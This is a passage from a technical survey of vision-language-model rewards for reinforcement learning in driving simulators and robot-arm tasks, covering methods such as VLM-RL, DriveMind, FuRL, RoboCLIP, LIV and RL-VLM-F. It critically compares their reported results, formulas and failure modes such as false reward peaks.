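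Because the factors are multiplied, a car drifting out of its lane gets almost no reward, however high the CLIP score. In a weighted sum, a high text score could make up for bad steering. But the formula also limits what the policy can learn from the text, because the score affects only the speed, and the steering depends on quantities the simulator measures exactly. If CLIP keeps giving a scene a low score, the best response is to park in the middle of the lane, which gets the full reward.

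VLM-RL's policy received a bird's-eye segmentation image of the surroundings, the car's steering angle, throttle and speed, and the next 15 points of the planned route. Colours in the image mark the drivable area, lane boundaries and other vehicles. Huang and colleagues say the system drives from camera images, but a real car would need a separate perception system to build such a map from its cameras. They also describe CLIP's input as resized camera images, although some of their examples show scores for bird's-eye views. The policy controlled steering, throttle and brake continuously and didn't use CLIP after training.

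### VLM-RL in CARLA

The agents trained for a million steps in a small simulated town with 20 other cars and no pedestrians, and they did not have to obey traffic lights. An episode ended if the car hit something, strayed more than 3 metres from the lane centre, or stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds.

Huang and colleagues compared VLM-RL with three kinds of reward. Among the hand-designed rewards, TIRL penalises only collisions, Chen-SAC adds up terms for speed, lane keeping and steering, and ChatScene-SAC adds up terms that favour smooth driving. Revolve uses reward code that a language model wrote with human feedback. The others are text-specified rewards from earlier work, which Huang and colleagues adapted to driving.

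The first column of numbers shows the share of episodes at the end of training that had a collision. The other columns show results from tests on ten fixed routes, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Episodes with a collision, training | Speed (km/h) | Route completion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | 1% | 0.4 | 1% | 0% |
| Chen-SAC | 12% | 21.4 | 29% | 8% |
| ChatScene-SAC | 88% | 17.7 | 88% | 73% |
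| Revolve | 76% | 18.4 | 92% | 83% |
| DeepMind's thresholded CLIP score | 19% | 0.5 | 2% | 0% |
| VLM-RM | 16% | 0.2 | 2% | 0% |
| LORD | 10% | 0.2 | 2% | 0% |
| LORD with a speed reward | 92% | 18.9 | 87% | 67% |
| VLM-RL | 68% | 19.3 | 97% | 93% |

The collision rate is misleading on its own, because a car that barely moves rarely hits anything. The agents trained only on a text score learned to stand almost still, as did the agent that was only penalised for collisions. LORD, which had succeeded in Highway-env, therefore failed when the car could stop. Adding a speed reward raised LORD's success rate from 0% to 67%, which suggests that much of VLM-RL's advantage over earlier text rewards comes from its terms for speed and lane position.

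The more demanding comparison is with the other rewards that did produce driving. VLM-RL succeeded on 93% of routes and Revolve on 83%, or about 28 and 25 of the 30 attempts across three runs. The paper's headline figures are a 10.5% lower collision rate and a 104.6% higher route completion than earlier methods. Both come from the training results, but the first is relative to Revolve and the second to LORD plus a speed reward.

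In four towns the agents had not trained in, VLM-RL succeeded on 70% to 100% of routes. It beat ChatScene-SAC in three of them and tied at 70% in the fourth, which had the longest routes. With twice as many cars on the road, its success rate was 80%, compared with 77% for ChatScene-SAC and 73% for Revolve. Its average speed at collision was 0.1 km/h, compared with 2.7 km/h for ChatScene-SAC and 3.5 km/h for Revolve.

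Success fell to 75% with only the desired text and to 77% with only the undesired text. This supports using both, but the comparison depends on the rescaling. A single cosine with half weight usually falls well outside the range from −0.03 to 0, so the same range would have fixed the target speed at the maximum or at zero. These runs must have used other ranges, and a less suitable range could account for some of the drop in success.

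The range may also explain an unexpected result with smaller CLIP models. An agent trained with ViT-H-14, the second largest, drove at only about 2 km/h, while one trained with the smaller ViT-L-14 drove fastest and crashed most. Different encoders produce scores at different levels, so a range that suits one encoder could reward standing still or driving at full speed when used with another.

Huang and colleagues did not test the state terms with a fixed target speed and no text, so we can't tell how much the two sentences contributed.

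### DriveMind rewrites the texts during training

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that missing test. Its method also changes the texts as the car drives. It stores recent image embeddings, and when a new one is far enough from all of them, a small generative VLM writes two new texts for the scene. The "present" text describes the current hazard, for example "the car is about to crash", and the "ideal" text describes what should happen instead. The small model learned to write these texts from examples generated by GPT-4.

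DriveMind adds the text score to the state terms:

r = r_task + ρ₁(r_speed × f_centre × f_angle × f_stability) + ρ₂(½ cos(v, w_ideal) − ½ cos(v, w_present)) + λ cos(v̂, w_ideal)

In the last term, v̂ is the image embedding that a small network predicts for the next step, so the agent receives a small extra reward for actions likely to lead towards the ideal text. The weight ρ₁ is much larger than ρ₂, which is much larger than λ. Wasif and colleagues describe the product as a strict safety veto, but a factor of zero makes only the product zero, and the agent still receives the text terms.

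The policy's input was similar to VLM-RL's. It consisted of a bird's-eye segmentation image, the car's speed, steering angle and rate of turning, and ten route points. The table shows the results in CARLA when Wasif and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time.

| Version | Speed (km/h) | Route completion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 19.4 | 98% | 97% |
| Without the text difference | 17.6 | 82% | 67% |
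| Without the state terms | 0.6 | 2% | 0% |
| Without the prediction | 19.2 | 92% | 87% |

The state terms contributed the most to performance. The car hardly moved without them, but it still completed most of its routes without the text difference. Adding the text difference raised the success rate from 67% to 97%, which is the best evidence among these studies that descriptions of good and bad scenes improve a reward that already measures speed and lane position. The agent without the text difference still used some text, because its prediction term uses the ideal text.

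DriveMind's 97% is slightly above VLM-RL's 93%, but this is weak evidence that rewriting the texts helps. Wasif and colleagues' scores for VLM-RL and the other methods are nearly identical to the 2024 results, so they were probably copied from the earlier paper rather than measured in new runs. Wasif and colleagues also did not test DriveMind with fixed texts. Changing the texts can also give the same image different rewards at different times, which Baumli and colleagues avoided by keeping theirs fixed.

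Wasif and colleagues also computed the text score on 10,000 real dashcam frames after converting them into bird's-eye maps. The average was 0.118, compared with 0.130 in CARLA, and 77% of frames had a positive score, compared with 88%. The scores therefore stay in a similar range on real roads, but these averages don't show whether dangerous frames scored lower than safe ones.

### DriveVLM-RL adds pedestrians and cyclists

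VLM-RL's undesired text describes two cars colliding, which says nothing about hitting a pedestrian. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, kept the two fixed texts and added a third that changes with the scene. An object detector looks at the view from the front of the car. If it finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal, a generative VLM, Qwen3-VL, receives the last few frames and describes the danger, for example "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". To keep the wording consistent, its prompt includes ten sample descriptions. CLIP then scores the front view against the clear-road text and this description:

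r_dynamic = ½ cos(v_front, w_des) − ½ cos(v_front, w_danger)

When the detector finds nothing on its list, this term is zero. The program adds the term to the fixed-text score for the bird's-eye image, rescales the sum and uses the result to set the target speed, as in VLM-RL. A collision brings a large penalty. The policy receives the same kinds of input as VLM-RL's, with a map drawn from CARLA's exact labels. The program uses the front view only to compute the reward.

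The detector makes the method practical, because Qwen3-VL can describe only about one scene per second. The detector also improved the reward. Success fell from 57% to 30% in a single run where Qwen3-VL described every frame. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to descriptions of imagined dangers on empty roads, such as a vehicle that might suddenly appear.

They made the traffic much harder by adding 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 cars, then retrained the earlier methods in it. The table shows averages over three training runs, each tested on ten routes.

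| Reward | Success | Collisions per route | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen-SAC | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 |
| Revolve | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| LORD | 0% | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

VLM-RL's success rate fell from 93% in the original tests to 40% here. Because a collision ends the episode, only about 10 percentage points of its 60% failure rate come from collisions. In the other failures, the car must have got stuck or left its lane. Chen-SAC, which uses a hand-designed reward, failed only by crashing. It did far worse than VLM-RL in the original tests but better here, so the ranking of these rewards depends heavily on the traffic.

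DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate, but its lead over Chen-SAC was small, at about 17 successful routes to 15. Huang and colleagues emphasise that its average speed at collision was 1.8 km/h, compared with 10.1 km/h for VLM-RL. These averages come from about six collisions for DriveVLM-RL and three for VLM-RL.

On roads without other traffic, ChatScene-PPO succeeded on 90% of routes, VLM-RL on 77% and DriveVLM-RL on 70%, so the text rewards made the agents less reliable there. All methods did badly in the four unseen towns, where ChatScene-PPO averaged 14% success, VLM-RL 7% and DriveVLM-RL 6%. However, DriveVLM-RL had the lowest speed at collision in each of these towns.

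### Learning to avoid people without a penalty

Huang and colleagues trained three methods without any collision penalty, because an agent penalized for every collision could learn to avoid people from the penalty alone. Hitting a car still ended the episode, which itself discourages crashes because the agent loses its future rewards. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist had no consequence, so the agent could learn to avoid them only from the rest of the reward.

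| Reward | Collisions with people during training | Episodes with such a collision, end of training | Distance per episode (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO, no text | 556 ± 11 | 33% | 1,390 |
| VLM-RL | 608 ± 35 | 34% | 1,024 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 476 ± 176 | 27% | 865 |

DriveVLM-RL hit 14% fewer people than ChatScene-PPO, whose reward contains no description of danger. Its results varied so much between the three runs that this difference could be due to chance. Its agents also drove shorter distances by the end of training, which gave them fewer opportunities to hit anyone. VLM-RL, whose text describes colliding cars, hit slightly more people than ChatScene-PPO. The experiment shows a modest effect at most, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the text score alone can teach an agent to anticipate danger. More than a quarter of the episodes still included a collision with a person.

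Results differ on how well a text score works without state terms. In DriveMind, the car barely moved without them. When Huang and colleagues removed them from DriveVLM-RL, the agent still succeeded on 40% of routes. They attribute the lower success rate to the car staying nearly stationary, but its average speed was 14.0 km/h, almost the same as with the full reward. This result comes from a single training run, so it may not be typical. Still, DriveVLM-RL's text score is the only one in these CARLA studies that produced real driving without added terms for speed or lane position.

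### Undesired text as a cost with a limit

LORD, VLM-RL and their successors combine danger and progress into one reward. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps them apart. The agent maximises its return from the reward r, but the expected total of a separate cost c must stay below a limit d:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

A description of good driving could supply r, and the undesired text could supply c.

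Suppose a cautious policy earns a total reward of 4 at a cost of 1, and a reckless one earns 10 at a cost of 6. Subtracting the cost with a weight of 1 gives 3 for the cautious policy and 4 for the reckless one, so training favours the reckless policy. With a weight of 2, the totals are 2 and −2, so training favours the cautious one. The user has to guess the weight, and one that works on quiet roads may fail in heavy traffic. A limit of 2 on the cost excludes the reckless policy no matter how much reward it earns.

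A common way to train such an agent is to use the reward r − λc and adjust λ during training, raising it while the cost c exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. The agent still learns from a reward with the weighted cost subtracted, but the limit determines that weight.

CLIP scores are awkward to use as a cost. A limit is useful only if the cost has a clear meaning, such as the share of time steps spent in danger, and a raw cosine of 0.27 has none. Treating the two texts separately would also bring back the influence of lighting and rendering, which VLM-RL cancels by taking the difference between their scores. A comparison like ZSRM's would avoid both problems. The cost would be 1 whenever the collision text fits the image better than the clear-road text, and 0 otherwise, so the limit would cap how often the scene looks more like a collision than a clear road.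 It would still cover only the dangers that the texts describe and CLIP recognises, so a car that left the road, as in Huang and colleagues' example, might incur no cost.

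## Correcting noisy text-image similarity for robot tasks

The driving rewards in the previous section used exact speed and lane position to make up for what CLIP missed. Errors in the similarity score matter more in robot-arm tasks, where success may depend on whether a gripper touches a handle only a few pixels wide. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark, adding a similarity score to the simulator's success signal lowered the average success rate from 37% to 28%. Researchers have tried to correct such scores with video encoders, a little training on the task itself, known symmetries and labelled example images.

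### A false peak on the way to an open door

A reward can rank most images correctly and still leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. The invented scores below are for a robot arm that has to open a door and spends ten time steps at each stage.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| 1: arm at rest | 0.22 |
| 2: arm moving toward the door | 0.24 |
| 3: gripper beside the door, touching nothing | 0.29 |
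| 4: gripper on the handle | 0.26 |
| 5: door ajar | 0.26 |
| 6: door half open | 0.27 |
| 7: door open | 0.31 |

The later stage has the higher score in 17 of the 21 possible pairs, and the open door scores highest. But stage 3 is a local maximum. An agent that moves on from there loses 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 in reward over the next 30 steps compared with waiting, and the open door then gives only 0.02 more per step. Without discounting, the agent needs 40 steps with the door open to make up the loss. If fewer than 70 steps remain in the episode, the best policy is to wait beside the door. If more remain, the agent still has to get through the lower-scoring stages by chance before it can learn that doing so increases its total reward.

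The curve is also flat between stages 4 and 5, so the agent earns no extra reward for pulling the handle. A third problem is that scores fluctuate between neighbouring frames. Suppose the score rises by 0.002 per step on average, but individual frames deviate from that trend with a standard deviation of 0.02. The later of two consecutive frames then scores higher only about 53% of the time. These deviations don't average out with practice, because the same image always gets the same score. The agent can therefore learn to return to an image that scores too high.

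In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a false peak in the reward for Meta-World's door-opening task. The arm moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, but without touching the handle. It stayed there and never succeeded during training. In a window-closing task, the gripper approached the window but did not touch the handle either. Fu and colleagues call such rewards "fuzzy" because they capture the rough meaning of the instruction but get details wrong.

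### Harm from undeserved rewards

A noisy reward function produces false positives, which reward behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and false negatives, which withhold a reward the agent has earned. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the harm from each in three games with sparse rewards. They fine-tuned CLIP-style encoders on expert play, then added the similarity between the agent's behaviour and written instructions to the game's own reward. For comparison, they gave other agents a text-free exploration bonus for unfamiliar observations.

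| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, changes over time | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Current frame with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Current frame with BiMI, plus exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents trained with either plain similarity reward did worse than agents with no added reward in all three games, though only slightly in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, agents earned reward even for falling off cliffs. The encoders also gave high scores to recordings played backward, to instructions with "do not" in front, and to pairs of subtasks done in the wrong order.

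To separate the effects of missed rewards and false positives, Huang and colleagues built an artificial reward from the true subgoals. One version left out a share of the correct rewards, and the other kept them all but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same share of locations on the map. The false positives did more damage. However, the second version was also noisier, because a map has far more locations than subgoals, so adding rewards at 10% of locations introduces many more mistakes than removing 10% of the correct rewards.

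Their correction, BiMI, pays out only once per instruction, when the similarity p exceeds a threshold q. They set q from examples of correct behaviour. BiMI also subtracts the share of recent time steps, f, at which the instruction seemed fulfilled:

r = max(1[p ≥ q] − f, 0)

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An instruction that seems fulfilled 40% of the time therefore yields a reward of only 0.6. BiMI tripled the single-frame reward's score in Minigrid. Combined with the exploration bonus, it beat the bonus alone clearly in Montezuma's Revenge but only slightly in Minigrid. In Crafter, all versions with text still scored well below the agent without added reward.

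False positives can also do harm while success is rising. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies to open a cabinet's middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model trained to judge robot videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true reward raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward.

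Most of the initial policy's failures made little progress and received low scores from Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored much higher than what the policy usually did, though on average no higher than opening the right one. An undeserved reward can thus change a policy's behavior without exceeding the reward for success.

### RoboCLIP's single score for a whole episode

If the score of each frame is unreliable, one option is to score the episode as a whole. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, record 128 frames, keep 32 of them, and encode the clip with S3D, the video encoder that LORD also used. S3D's training videos included no robots. The reward is zero until the last step T, when the agent receives

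r_T = z_task · z_video

where z_task is the embedding of either a sentence or a video of someone doing the task. An agent can no longer collect reward for every step it spends at a false peak. But a single reward per episode makes credit assignment harder. The policy reads the simulator's exact state, and only the reward uses pixels.

Given text such as "robot closing green drawer", RoboCLIP agents learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button in Meta-World. They earned more than twice the true reward of agents trained with two imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL, on one demonstration given as a sequence of exact states. Those methods normally need many demonstrations, so this was a weak test of RoboCLIP. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup, the arm sometimes reached the object but did not complete the task. Further training on one demonstration that included the robot's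 actions fixed this.

Sontakke and colleagues used a demonstration video in place of text in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen that S3D represents poorly. One video was enough to teach a robot arm to move a kettle and open two kinds of cabinet. Comparing two videos from the same simulator avoids the mismatch between a sentence and unfamiliar graphics. But the arm also copied movements the user may not have wanted, including a wide swing from one demonstration and a twirl of the wrist from another.

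The text and video experiments used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. The drawer task allows a better comparison. Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a video of a robot pressing a button, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". The edited embedding produced a better policy than either the sentence alone or the simulator's dense reward. This suggests that the video supplied information about the motion that the sentence lacked.

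When the researchers replaced S3D with ordinary CLIP and scored only the last frame, the agents learned almost nothing useful. The researchers attribute this to the missing motion information, though the two encoders were also trained on different data. In all of these experiments, they chose the best saved policy by its true reward, which a user with only a sentence describing the task could not do.

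### LIV, an embedding trained to show progress

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) changed the encoder's training so that scores would rise smoothly during a task. It further trained a CLIP model on 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens. One part of the loss matches the last frame of each clip with its caption, as in CLIP. The other part trains similarity to the last frame to act as a value function, an estimate of future reward, so it should rise steadily as the person gets closer to finishing. The robot's reward is how much the image's similarity to the goal text changes from one frame to the next.

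Ma and colleagues tested the reward with a planner that searches for high-scoring sequences of actions. On six Meta-World tasks, the planner succeeded 29.7% of the time with LIV and 18.2% with CLIP. In Franka Kitchen, it almost always failed with either model. Training LIV further on recordings from each simulator raised the planner's success rate to 55.2% in Meta-World and 20.0% in Franka Kitchen.

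The same recordings helped much less when Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on them with CLIP's own loss, which gave 30.7% and 3.2%. That loss brought the last frame and the sentence closer together but left the scores for the frames in between uneven and highly variable. Training CLIP with LIV's loss gave 45.3% and 15.2%. The agent therefore needs guidance during the task as well as a better match between the finished task and its description.

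### FuRL's small layers and second agent

Fu and colleagues used LIV's embeddings, but the false peaks remained. Their method needs the simulator's sparse success signal and adds the similarity score to it with a weight of 0.05. They use the success signal to correct the score as well. A small two-layer network on top of each encoder adjusts its embeddings, while the encoders themselves stay fixed. For a pair of images of which one should score higher, the loss is

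max(0, r(worse) − r(better) + δ)

where δ is the margin by which the better image should win. Images from successful attempts should beat images from failed ones, and later images in a successful attempt should beat earlier ones. Take a frame from stage 3 of the toy example, in an attempt that failed, and a frame from stage 4 of an attempt that succeeded. With a margin of 0.05, the loss is 0.29 − 0.26 + 0.05 = 0.08, and reducing it lowers the false peak relative to the frame on the handle.

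This correction has to learn from a successful attempt, which an agent stuck at a false peak never produces. Fu and colleagues therefore train a second agent on the success signal alone. The two agents take turns controlling the arm within an episode and learn from each other's experience, so the second can move the arm away from places where the first would get stuck. They stop taking turns once they have collected 2,500 images from successful attempts. Until the first success, an optional photograph of the goal helps rank failed attempts.

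The table gives average success over ten Meta-World tasks with fixed goals and five training runs per task.

| Reward and method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Success signal only | 37% |
| VLM-RM, no success signal | 0% |
| Success signal plus LIV score | 28% |
| Success signal plus CLIP score | 38% |
| Success signal plus LIV score, with second agent | 54% |
| FuRL without goal photograph | 70% |
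| FuRL | 76% |
| FuRL with CLIP in place of LIV | 70% |

The second agent accounts for more than half of the improvement from 28% to 76%. FuRL also beat the success signal alone when its networks did not start from a pretrained model's embeddings, so some of its advantage comes from the success labels and better exploration rather than from language. Although LIV was built for robot rewards, its uncorrected score did worse than CLIP's. Every method failed completely at peg insertion and pick-and-place, which require several steps in the right order.

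When the goal position changed between episodes, FuRL's lead over the success signal alone shrank, with FuRL at 65% and the success signal at 50%. The policies in these tests took exact states as input. Fu and colleagues also trained a policy from camera images to open a window, and it learned much faster with FuRL than with the success signal alone. These comparisons show that a corrected text score can speed up learning from a sparse state-based reward, but they do not include a hand-designed dense reward.

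### Structure-aware fine-tuning

Koussios and colleagues correct the score without success labels, using facts about the environment that a user can state in advance. In CartPole, for example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as good as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so an image and its mirror image should get the same reward. An upside-down image should get a different one. While the policy trains, their method adjusts a small set of added weights in CLIP's image encoder, about 0.2% of the total, to reduce

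L = β · std(r(o), r(o⁺)) − (1 − β) · std(r(o), r(o⁻))

Here std is the standard deviation, o⁺ is one or more images that should score the same as o, and o⁻ is one or more images that should score differently. Suppose an image o scores 0.28, its mirror image (o⁺) scores 0.24, and the upside-down version (o⁻) scores 0.27. The standard deviation of two values is half their difference, so with β = 0.5 the loss is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075. If training changes the mirror image's score to 0.27 and the upside-down version's to 0.22, the loss falls to −0.0125.

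A second loss suits tasks such as MountainCar, which has no useful symmetry. For every pair of time steps in a window, it divides the reward difference and the distance between the states by their respective averages, then penalises reward differences that are out of proportion to the distance. This flattens sudden spikes in the reward but requires the exact states, which the policy also takes as input with either loss.

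Both losses depend only on the size of differences between scores. Reflecting every score about the average, so that the best image became the worst, would change neither loss. The method therefore needs an encoder that already generally scores better states higher. Koussios and colleagues found the same limit in practice, where the method helped some encoders that were too noisy to train a policy, but not those that were badly wrong about the task.

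Their main tests also started from a small CLIP model that they had trained on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. They then removed the true reward and compared training with and without the new losses. The table shows the EPIC distance to the true reward, where lower is better.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| MountainCar | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Moving an arm to a target | 0.34 | 0.31 |
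| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Agents trained on the corrected reward learned faster than those trained on the uncorrected one and came closer to matching agents trained on the state-based true reward. When the encoder had not seen the true reward, the agent learned CartPole only with the correction. This result is more relevant to a user who has no true reward, but CartPole is the simplest of the four tasks and has an obvious symmetry.

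Without symmetries, the alternative would be to ask people which of two images is better. Koussios and colleagues simulated such answers from the true reward and needed between 670 and 13,516 of them per task to match their method. The method saves this human effort but requires more computation. Training on the cube took 63 hours with it and 29 without.

### Forty labelled images for twenty subgoals

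Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, give the reward model examples of the intermediate stages of a task. They tested this in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. They divided an expert's solution into 20 ordered subgoals, wrote a text for each, and labelled two frames per subgoal. The policy learned from 84-by-84-pixel colour images, without access to the exact state.

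For a new image, the method first computes the usual CLIP score for each of the 20 texts. It then adjusts these scores towards the labels of the most similar example images. A formula gives the size of each adjustment directly, so the encoder needs no further training. A softmax turns the results into probabilities, and the reward is the expected stage:

r(o) = Σ_n w_n p(n | o)

The weights w_n run from 0 for the first subgoal to 19 for the last. If the probabilities are 0.1 for weight 8, 0.7 for weight 9 and 0.2 for weight 10, the weighted sum is 9.1. Dividing by the maximum weight of 19 gives a reward of 0.48.

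A final check guards against false positives by giving no reward to images that are not similar enough to any of the 40 examples. This makes some false negatives more likely, for instance when the agent finds a good route the expert did not take.

Agents trained with this reward reached almost perfect success within a million steps. They learned faster than agents given a state-based reward, either for completing each of the three main events or for getting closer to each subgoal. VLM-RM failed, both with the final goal text and with a weighted sum of scores for all the subgoal texts. Adding subgoal texts was therefore not enough, and the labelled images probably supplied most of the useful information.

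Choi and colleagues designed the state-based rewards themselves, so a better hand-designed reward might have closed the gap. The method also depends on the expert's route. In a separate test, they used the learned values to guide an agent from random starting positions. The agent reached the goal within 100 steps in 17.8% of cases when the examples came from one expert solution and in 22.9% when they came from three.

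The method did not carry over to a simulated humanoid that had to stand up. Given 100 labelled images, the reward model correctly tracked the stages of a recorded movement, but the policy trained from pixels with this reward failed. The similarity check accepted images that looked like the examples but were irrelevant to the task.

### Reward-Zero's shaping potential

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, need only the goal text and the first image of the episode to compute their score:

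Φ(s) = 0.7 cos(image, goal text) − 0.3 cos(image, first image)

The second term favours images that look different from the starting image. This can help when similarity to the goal text barely changes from one frame to the next, but it also rewards any visible change, including knocking over an object.

Before training agents, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the CLIP similarity score rises with progress. They took frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from six successful episodes of simulated robot tasks, which gave 18 transitions. The score rose on 13 of them. They also had a generative VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, describe each frame and compared its description with the goal text. With the better prompts, this score rose on 12. The one-transition difference is too small to show that CLIP is more accurate, but CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per frame, while the captioning method took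 about 2 seconds.

The prompt mattered more than the choice between these methods. When the prompt allowed the VLM to output "No actions completed", it did so for every frame, and the score did not rise on any of the transitions. Even CLIP's score rose throughout only two of the six episodes. It was least reliable for small objects, such as a peg about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input. Like other tests on fixed recordings, this one could not detect false peaks in the score that an agent might find outside the recordings.

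The reward uses Φ or its change since the previous step as a base, and adds a bonus:

r = r_base + β σ(k(Φ − τ)) (1 + max(0, ΔΦ))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as Φ passes the threshold τ. Rewarding the change in Φ is close to potential-based shaping, but the bonus also rewards the agent for staying in a high-scoring state, so shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not apply. With typical CLIP scores, the bonus would be tiny at the suggested settings of τ = 0.7 and k = 10. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the goal text and 0.9 with the first image gives Φ = −0.06 and a σ of about 0.0005. Those settings better suit similarities between two sentences, which is how the paper first defines Φ.

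Zhang and colleagues added the CLIP reward to a hand-designed dense reward and trained a four-legged robot to walk to a target. The robot succeeded more often than with the hand-designed reward alone, and training was more stable. They do not specify what the policy observes. The result supports using CLIP to supplement a state-based reward, but the robot was never trained on the CLIP reward alone.

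## Rewards learned from a vision-language model's comparisons of images with RL-VLM-F

The corrections in the previous section all start from the similarity between two embeddings. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead showed a generative VLM pairs of images and asked it which image was closer to the goal. A small network then learned a reward from thousands of these answers. With this reward, agents learned to open a drawer and straighten a rope in simulation, tasks on which the plain CLIP score did poorly.

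### One round of questions

The agent begins without a reward and explores by seeking unfamiliar states. The program stores an image of every state the agent visits. Training then repeats the following steps, with the numbers used for the robot-arm tasks:

1. The policy acts for 4,000 steps and learns from the current reward network.
2. The program draws 40 pairs of images at random from the store.
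3. For each pair, the VLM describes both images and any difference between them with respect to the goal.
4. A second query repeats this description and asks, "Is the goal better achieved in Image 1 or Image 2?" The VLM returns 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 if it is unsure or sees no difference.
5. The program discards the undecided pairs and trains the reward network on the other labels.
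6. The updated network recalculates the reward of every stored step.

For a new task, the user writes only the goal, such as "to straighten the blue rope". The text affects only the labels. The reward network receives just an image, so every goal needs its own network. This network scores every step, while the VLM compares about one pair per 100 steps.

The policies learned from exact states, such as the positions of 64 points on a cloth. Only the VLM and the reward network used images. Wang and colleagues made the images easier to judge by rendering the robot arm transparent and centring the camera on the object. They suggest that software could paint the arm out of images from a real robot.

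### Fitting a reward with the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that one item wins a comparison. If the reward network gives images A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the VLM prefers B is

P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The loss is −ln P(B beats A) if the VLM chose B, and −ln(1 − P(B beats A)) if it chose A.

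Suppose image A shows a closed drawer and has a score of 0.2, and image B shows a half-open one and has a score of 0.5. Then P = 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) = 0.57. If the VLM chose B, the loss is 0.55. Training might move the scores to 0 and 0.9, which raises P to 0.71 and lowers the loss to 0.34. If the VLM had chosen A, the initial loss would have been 0.85, and training would have raised A's score relative to B's.

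Under the same formula, if the VLM picks B in 80% of comparisons between images like these, the loss is lowest when P = 0.8, which means a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 between the scores. At 60%, the gap is only 0.41. Random mistakes therefore shrink the reward for progress without reversing it. But if the VLM is wrong about some kind of image more than half the time, the gap changes sign and the agent learns to seek the worse state.

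### Why a question, and why a comparison

CLIP's image embedding can lose details that matter, such as which object is on the left. A generative VLM processes the image and the question together, so the question can determine which image details it uses. The question can also require comparing two images, which a single similarity score cannot express.

Wang and colleagues also tested asking the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1 instead of comparing pairs. With the same number of queries, scoring did worse on every task. For the drawer, most scores were 0, and the reward network learned to output 0 for every image. Scores are useful only if the VLM applies the scale in the same way across thousands of separate queries. A comparison doesn't need such a scale because both images are in the same query, but it gives only their order, so the network needs many comparisons.

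Comparing images does not help if the model misreads the scene. Chen and colleagues gave several models 100 image pairs for each of ten tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled between 70% and 91% of pairs correctly, depending on the task. CLIP's similarity score picked the correct image in 67% of CartPole pairs but only 7% of drawer pairs, which means it ranked most drawer pairs backward.

### From balancing a pole to folding a cloth

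The seven tasks were CartPole, three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), and three tasks with deformable materials (folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it). Rewards for cloth are especially awkward to design by hand, because the formula has to track many points and a different fold may need different points.

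CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that scores how well an image and text match, solved only CartPole. The text version of RoboCLIP, which scores a video of the whole episode, did poorly on the three arm tasks. In a more demanding comparison, RL-VLM-F matched the same learning method trained with labels computed from the true reward on every task except the cloth. It did better on sweeping, perhaps because the simulator's hand-designed reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary. On most tasks, RL-VLM-F's final performance also matched that of agents trained directly on the hand-designed reward.

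Wang and colleagues used Gemini-Pro for up to 20,000 comparisons on each arm task, 12,000 each on the rope and water tasks, and 10,000 on CartPole. Gemini-Pro performed poorly on the cloth task, so they switched to GPT-4V there. A usage quota limited them to 500 comparisons, which may explain part of the gap on that task.

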